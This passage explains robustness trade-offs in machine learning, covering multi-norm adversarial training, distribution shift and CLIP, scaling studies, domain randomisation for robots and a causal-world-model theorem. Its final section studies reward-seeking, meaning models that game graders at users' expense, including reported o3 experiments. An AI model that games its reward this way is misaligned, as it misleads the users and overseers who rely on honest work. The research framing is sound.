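1. The ℓ∞ attacker can give a cat the weak features of a dog while leaving its ears unchanged.
2. The ℓ1 attacker can reverse a dog's ear measurement while leaving its weak features unchanged.
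3. Both attacks produce animals with a cat's ears and a dog's weak features, and the two groups are statistically identical.
4. If a classifier calls a share a of these animals cats, it is right about a share a of the attacked cats but only 1 − a of the attacked dogs. The same is true, with the animals swapped, when the ℓ∞ attacker alters dogs and the ℓ1 attacker alters cats.
5. The classifier's accuracies against the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, for an average of 50%. Any stronger attack within the same limits can only lower this.

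Adding attacks can never raise the best accuracy a classifier can guarantee, and here it lowers it sharply. A classifier can guarantee 95% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacker alone and over 99% against the ℓ1 attacker alone, but at most 50% against both. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. In that case, the average accuracy can exceed 50% only by an amount that shrinks as the number of positions to which the attacker can move the strong feature grows.

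### Training against several kinds

Real photographs were much less difficult. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models against ℓ∞ changes, ℓ1 changes or both. The last column below gives union accuracy, the share of photographs that a model labels correctly whichever attack is used.

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
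| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered clean accuracy by less than a point compared with training against ℓ∞ changes alone. Robustness fell more, with the joint model doing 5.3 points worse against ℓ∞ changes than a model trained only on those, and 3.7 points worse against ℓ1 changes than a model trained only on those. In most of Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, training against several kinds of change added 5 to 10 points of error.

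The two attacks mostly succeeded on the same pictures. If they had succeeded on unrelated pictures, the joint model's union accuracy would have been lower, at about 41%. The joint model was 100% accurate on its training pictures, so its errors were mainly on new ones, which suggests that more training data might have helped.

Training computation grew in proportion to the number of kinds of perturbation, because each kind required a separate attack. If training with one ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as standard training, training with three would take roughly 25 times as much.

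Results on MNIST were worse and harder to interpret. Models trained separately against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks each resisted their own type on at least 71% of digits, but the union accuracy of a model trained against all three was only 52.4%. Part of the problem was gradient masking, in which small alterations to a picture hardly change the model's error, so an attack that uses those changes to choose its next alteration can't make progress. One MNIST model that Tramèr and Boneh had trained only against ℓ∞ changes appeared to resist a standard ℓ2 attack on 78.1% of digits. Another attack, which tried altered pictures and used only the model's answers, reduced this to 14.0%. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

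Maini and colleagues reduced the conflict with a better training method. Earlier methods ran a complete attack for each norm, then trained on the strongest result or on all of them. Theirs builds a single attack, testing one move for each norm at every step and keeping whichever increases the error most. It still has to test every move, but it calculates the gradient only once per step. On CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, the results were as follows:

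| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Strongest of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Single combined attack | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

A model's union accuracy can't exceed its ℓ∞ accuracy, and the ℓ∞ specialist reached only 50.7%. Training with the combined attack reduced the gap between union accuracy and that figure from 10.1 points to 3.7. Most of the original gap therefore came from a weakness of the earlier training methods rather than from a conflict between norms. The remaining gap could be larger or smaller with a different network, and training with the combined attack gave a clean accuracy 3.5 points lower than training on all three attacks.

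### Attacks outside the training list

Many developers still train and test against a single norm. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from a public ranking based on ℓ∞ attacks. Their robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst of several norms than under ℓ∞ attacks alone. This figure is uncertain because the abstract gives it as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the main text gives that gap as 11.2 points. A large drop is still plausible because Maini and colleagues' ℓ∞ specialist lost 35 points in a similar comparison.

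Attackers can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh took a CIFAR-10 model trained against both ℓ∞ changes and rotations, then attacked it with a mixture of the two, each at reduced strength. Its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same kind of mixture lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less on CIFAR-10, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Sending each picture to a specialist

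A developer can also keep several specialists and choose between them for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh describe a simple case in which rotating a CIFAR-10 picture gives it black edges, so a program could send pictures with black edges to a rotation specialist and the rest to an ℓ∞ specialist. If each attacker used only one method, this would give the best available average. But an attacker may be able to mislead the program that chooses, and the combined system may resist neither attack even though each specialist resists one.

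*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tries to reduce this risk in a mixture-of-experts model, which has several versions of some layers and a router that selects one for each input.

1. They trained one network against ℓ1 changes and another against ℓ∞ changes.
2. They then trained a continuous path of networks between the two. Networks near each end were best against that end's attack, while some in the middle were better against ℓ2 changes.
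3. They discarded any network whose accuracy against its worst attack was more than two points below the best on the path. Even if an attacker misled the router, the selected expert would then have some protection.
4. From the remaining networks they chose four experts, one for unaltered pictures and one for each norm. Only the three layers that mattered most for robustness had separate versions, and the experts shared all the others.

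On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, union accuracy was 2.37 points higher than with the best rival method tested, and on a 100-class version of ImageNet it was 2.13 points higher. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also higher, at 58.3% compared with 54.7% for Maini and colleagues' method. The experts improved clean accuracy and resistance to all three norms together, so the single networks can't have been at the limit of what was possible.

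The gains are still modest. The new model correctly labelled fewer than 20% of CIFAR-100 images under ℓ∞ attack alone. It also required two specialist networks, a path between them and a final round of training. But updating only 30% of the path's parameters cut the time for that stage by about 36%.

### How much of the price is inherent

Developers now give up much less clean accuracy for robustness. Maini and colleagues' ℓ∞ specialist had 83.3% clean accuracy and 50.7% robust accuracy. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68% and 73.71% with almost the same limit on changes to the image. The tests used different attacks, but the gains are large. Both accuracies rose, as one would expect from Kitano's argument about systems with room to improve.

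Much of this improvement came from larger networks, more data and more computing, so developers partly exchanged one burden for another. Better methods can reduce the total burden. For example, *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that controlling the correlations between a network's weights makes several existing forms of adversarial training more effective.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the best ordinary classifiers are almost 100% accurate on CIFAR-10, so robustness still lowered clean accuracy by about six points in 2024. Some of that loss may be permanent if unaltered photographs contain useful features that a small change can flip. Tsipras and colleagues modeled how this could happen, but their model does not measure how much of the six-point loss comes from such features.

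The clearest inherent loss comes from changes that alter what a picture shows, because no training method can recover an answer that the picture no longer supports. Researchers could reduce this loss by setting a smaller limit on the changes or by excluding pictures that the changes have made invalid.

It is harder to tell how much of the conflict between different kinds of attack is inherent. The conflict is unavoidable in Tramèr and Boneh's data model, but on CIFAR-10 a better training method removed most of it for three norms. Defending against more kinds of attack may be much harder. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Against the worst of these, the models did worse than random guessing.

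## Robustness learned from varied data

Training image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them lowered their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Ordinary variety may instead raise accuracy, so a classifier trained on pictures of cats in snow, in cartoons and in bad light might also get better at recognising cats in good light. If that were generally true, systems would not have to give up more performance to handle a wider range of conditions.

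The claim is that adding training data from other conditions either maintains or improves a learner's performance in the nominal condition. This is compatible with the earlier argument that extra conditions can only shrink the set of acceptable designs. That argument is about the best possible designs, but a learner with limited data rarely finds the best design even for its nominal condition, and data from other conditions may bring it closer.

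Suppose a shop wants to correct a constant error in its scales, and each test weighing also has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 grams. If the shop averages ten weighings, the expected squared error of its correction is 10. Nine other shops with the same model of scales also make ten weighings each. Averaging all 100 reduces the contribution of noise to 1, but the constant error differs between scales. If it varies with a standard deviation of s grams, the first shop's expected squared error is 1 + 0.9s².

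| Variation between scales (s) | Own ten weighings | All 100 weighings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 10 | 1.9 |
| 3 g | 10 | 9.1 |
| 5 g | 10 | 23.5 |

The other shops' data help if s is below about 3.2 grams. If every shop made 1,000 weighings, the other shops' data would help only if s were below about 0.3 grams. Variety therefore improves nominal performance most when the conditions have a lot in common and data from the nominal condition are scarce. A shop that counted its own weighings more heavily, by the right amount, would never do worse on average by including the other shops' data. But if the conditions had nothing in common, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, the extra data would be useless.

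Even when varied data removes the loss of nominal performance, someone still has to make the other 90 weighings. In machine learning, the equivalent requirement is more data, more computing and often a larger model.

### From one photo collection to the web

For years, results from image classifiers offered little evidence that varied training data could improve robustness. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The models that did best on the old test still did best on the new one, and each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found similar linear relationships for many other distribution shifts.

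These lines suggested that improving a model on the old data was the way to improve it on new data. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed measuring how far a model lies above the line, which they called effective robustness. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 2020 and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave none on naturally occurring shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap in accuracy between the old and new data.

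CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, broke the pattern much more clearly. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text, about 300 times the number of pictures in ImageNet's training set. It could label ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary ImageNet classifier that did equally well on the original test.

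| Test pictures | ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Recht and colleagues' new test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects at odd angles | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

CLIP was at least as accurate as this classifier on the original ImageNet test, but much less accurate than a version of itself specialised for ImageNet. When OpenAI fitted CLIP's final layer to ImageNet's labelled pictures, accuracy on the original test rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Part of that gain probably comes from learning ImageNet's labelling conventions, which no amount of web data would reliably teach.

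Some of this trade-off was avoidable. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that averaging the weights of the original model and a fine-tuned version raised accuracy on shifted pictures by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The averaging required no extra computation during fine-tuning or use.

In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested several explanations for CLIP's robustness, including the number of training pictures, the use of text and the training method, and concluded that the main cause was the variety of the pictures. Variety could help by teaching the model what all pictures of a dog have in common, or simply by including plenty of sketched dogs. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on web pictures with drawings and other renditions removed. The models did much worse on renditions, so a significant part of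 CLIP's robustness came from having the test conditions in its training data. A developer who relies on that kind of robustness has to collect examples of each new condition.

### What more data and larger models add

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. The researchers altered test pictures in six ways, such as laying coloured geometric patterns over them or changing their style. An alteration counted as a successful attack if it made a model mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly before. The researchers didn't use the inner workings of the models to design the alterations, so these tests resemble a distribution shift more than a determined attack.

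On average, attack success fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training pictures and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. In the fit for training pictures, attack success falls from about 36% with the smallest training set to 23% with the largest, which is 18,000 times bigger. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by about as much.

Returns diminish because the fits predict the same 13.4-point drop in attack success for each tenfold increase in parameters. Growing from 100 million to 1 billion parameters adds 900 million, while the next 13.4-point drop requires another 9 billion. The proportional reduction grows, though. If attack success starts at 40%, it falls to about 27% and then 13%, so the first step removes a third of the successful attacks and the second removes half of those left. A third step would take the rate below zero, so the line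 has to flatten at some point.

These figures don't isolate the effect of data or model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), and the models differed in architecture and training method. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two models from another family nearly matched it, despite having about 155 times as much training data. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's results partly to careful selection of its training images. Most CLIP models in the study were less robust than expected for their amount of training data, probably because the text attached to web images is often poor.

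Training on one kind of variation also did little to make classifiers robust to another. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three smaller classifiers on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns, and the classifiers became robust to patterns of other shapes but not to new colours. Six people who classified some of the altered pictures stayed above 93% accuracy even when the patterns were at their strongest, so the pictures were still recognisable.

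Text search gives more direct evidence of what robustness requires. In dense retrieval, a model turns each query and each document into a list of numbers and ranks documents by how well the lists match. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained such models at many sizes on Chinese and English web searches, then tested them on other subjects and kinds of text. Performance on ordinary searches improved most with larger models, while robustness improved most with more data. A developer who wants both therefore needs both a larger model and more data. They estimate that improving a leading 7-billion-parameter model by 10% on each measure would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. If computing grows in proportion to parameters times data, that is 250 times as much computing. They fitted their curves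 to models with at most 87 million parameters, so the estimate is a long extrapolation.

At a fixed size and with fixed data, they still found a frontier along which greater robustness meant worse performance on ordinary searches. Most common training methods fell short of that frontier. Adjusting the balance between the two goals at every training step improved the efficiency of scaling by a factor of up to 2.5, so some of the apparent need for bigger models came from poor training, as it did for image classifiers. Larger models may still be necessary in some cases, as the law of robustness suggests, but neither of these studies tests that law.

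### Robots and randomised physics

Engineers train many robot controllers in simulation, where falls do no damage. Since no simulator matches a real machine exactly, they often use domain randomisation, which changes the friction, masses, delays and other details from one practice run to the next. They hope the real robot will then behave like one more variation.

OpenAI used this method in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested positions. On the real hand, a controller trained with randomisation achieved a median of 13 turns before failing, compared with zero for one trained without it. Learning the task in simulation took about 100 years of simulated practice with randomisation and about 3 years without it, so the added robustness mostly required more computing.

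Too much variety can make a controller timid. Suppose a robot has to push a cart exactly one metre, and a push of size u moves it g × u metres, where g is the strength of the motor. The real motor has g = 1, so the best push is 1. In simulation, g varies evenly between 1 − w and 1 + w. A controller that can't tell how strong the motor is, and learns to minimise the average squared error, chooses

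u = E[g]/E[g²] = 1/(1 + w²/3).

| Motor strengths in training | Push | Shortfall with the real motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0 cm |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.97 | 3 cm |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.89 | 11 cm |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.79 | 21 cm |

A controller trained on motors of varied strength pushes less because a strong motor magnifies any push, and the largest errors count most. While the range of strengths is small, the loss in performance grows with the square of that range, so adding slight variety barely reduces performance.

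A controller with a memory can avoid much of this caution. It could give the cart a small push, see how far it moved, and use that to decide what to do next. OpenAI's robot hand had such a memory, and after five simulated seconds of handling a block, the memory held enough information to predict correctly, 80% of the time, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Engineers can also narrow the range by measuring the real machine. In a 2025 paper on a system called ASAP, Tairan He and colleagues argued that domain randomisation often makes humanoid robots too cautious for athletic movements. They trained controllers in simulation to imitate human motions, then recorded what happened on a real robot. They used the recordings to model the difference between the simulation and the real robot, and corrected the simulator with that model for further training. This reduced tracking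 error, the distance between the intended and actual movements, by up to 52.7% in their transfer tests. However, the correction is specific to that robot, so a worn motor or a different type of robot would need new recordings.

### What a robust agent has to know

Varied data might also force a learner to understand why things happen. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. The paper describes an environment using a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. Unlike a record of what usually occurs together, the model also predicts what happens when someone intervenes, for example by fixing the value of one variable.

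Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its own payoff but not the rest of the environment, as with a forecaster or a classifier.
- Some change in the environment would change which decision is best.
- Each variable has a finite number of possible values, and we know how payoffs depend on the decision and the environment.
- The agent decides well under every "local" intervention, which resets or relabels one variable without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions.

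If the agent decides optimally in all these cases, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The only exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

Suppose a grower decides each afternoon whether to cover some seedlings. Covering them costs £2, and a frost destroys £10 worth of uncovered seedlings, so the grower should cover them when the chance of frost is above 20%. Half of all nights are clear. Frost occurs on 40% of clear nights and 10% of cloudy ones, or 25% overall. An observer who knows the costs but nothing about the weather can infer the 40% chance of frost on clear nights from the grower's decisions.

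1. The observer describes a night that will certainly be clear with probability q, and on which heaters will otherwise prevent any frost. The chance of frost is 0.4q.
2. A grower who decides perfectly covers the seedlings only if q is above 0.5.
3. The observer sees the decision change at 0.5 and divides 0.2 by 0.5 to get 40%.

A similar question that mixes cloudy nights with certain frost gives the 10%.

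The grower also has to know the direction of cause and effect. Suppose that frost somehow cleared the sky, instead of a clear sky causing frost. Forcing the sky to be clear would then leave the chance of frost at 25%, and the decision should change at q = 0.8. But the records of ordinary nights could look exactly the same in both cases, so the grower couldn't learn the direction from them, however many there were. Richens and Everitt make the same point about a classifier whose labels cause the features it observes. Even unlimited training data generally isn't enough to determine the direction, so the classifier needs other evidence before it can adapt to every shift.

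An observer can infer an approximate model from an imperfect agent's decisions, and when regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. If the grower's decisions could lose up to 50p a night compared with the best ones, the observer's estimate of the 40% could be from 32% to 53%. With a limit of 5p, the estimate would be between 39% and 41%. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a nearly correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

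The wider the range of conditions a grower must handle, the more the grower needs to know. A grower who faces only ordinary nights needs to know only that frost is more than 20% likely, and should always cover the seedlings. One who must cope with any change to the sky needs to know both conditional probabilities and the direction of cause. If ten yes-or-no factors influence frost, there can be 1,024 such probabilities, and an eleventh factor doubles the number. The number is much smaller if the factors combine in a simple way, for instance if each one just adds to the chance of frost. The extra knowledge doesn't make the grower's decisions on ordinary nights any worse, but acquiring it may require experiments.

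Varied training does not always produce a causal model. An agent that does well under a few shifts may need only a few rules of thumb. The theorem also shows what an observer could work out from an agent's decisions, not that there is a causal diagram inside the agent. It does not cover robots and other agents that change their surroundings. In 2025, Richens and other colleagues proved a related result for some of these agents, those that can pursue many different goals over many steps.

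### Consistency on easy questions

Leading language models have learned from some of the most varied data ever assembled, yet they still occasionally fail on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often, using 544 questions that are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

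The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average was 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right. With several tries, the five models got at least one right answer in every group, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so every time.

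For the other models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently reached 80 points. About 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text and symbols. This fits McDonald and colleagues' finding that reasoning can't make up for misreading an image.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so these scores understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. They also didn't compare models with broader and narrower training, so the results can't show whether broader training raised or lowered consistency. The results do show that a high average over varied questions can hide failures on close variants of the same question. A company that plans to let a model work unsupervised needs to measure those failures separately.

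### Strategies that work everywhere

A learner may find something that its training conditions share but that isn't what the developer wanted it to learn. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The model could earn reward by doing what the user wants, or by reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly and producing that, whether or not it helps anyone.

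Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a developer can run at most 20 rounds of training, and each round doubles the odds of any strategy that earns reward in the environment used for that round. Each environment has a local habit that works only there, such as copying the format of a typical answer. A general strategy works in every environment but starts out 10,000 times rarer than each local habit.

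| Environments | Rounds in each | Growth of each local habit | Growth of the general strategy | General strategy compared with each habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 1 million times | about 1 million times | 10,000 times rarer |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 times | about 1 million times | 10 times rarer |
| 4 | 5 | 32 times | about 1 million times | 3 times more common |
| 10 | 2 | 4 times | about 1 million times | 26 times more common |

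*Physics of RL*, an essay with a more detailed toy model, similarly finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

In real training, a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and the reward it earns together predict its growth better than frequency alone, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A very rare strategy may therefore take a long time to spread, or never appear in enough answers for training to reinforce it.

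Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety helps it as well as reward-seeking. The two strategies earn the same reward where the grader judges correctly, but reward-seeking earns more where the grader makes a mistake that a model can exploit. Adding a hundred environments with the same kind of grading error would strengthen reward-seeking, while adding a few in which exploiting the error loses reward would weaken it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* supports the second claim, since its researchers could predict how far a change in the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

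The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often chose what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be correct. A direct test of the prediction would need to vary the number of environments while holding computing fixed, and neither experiment did this.
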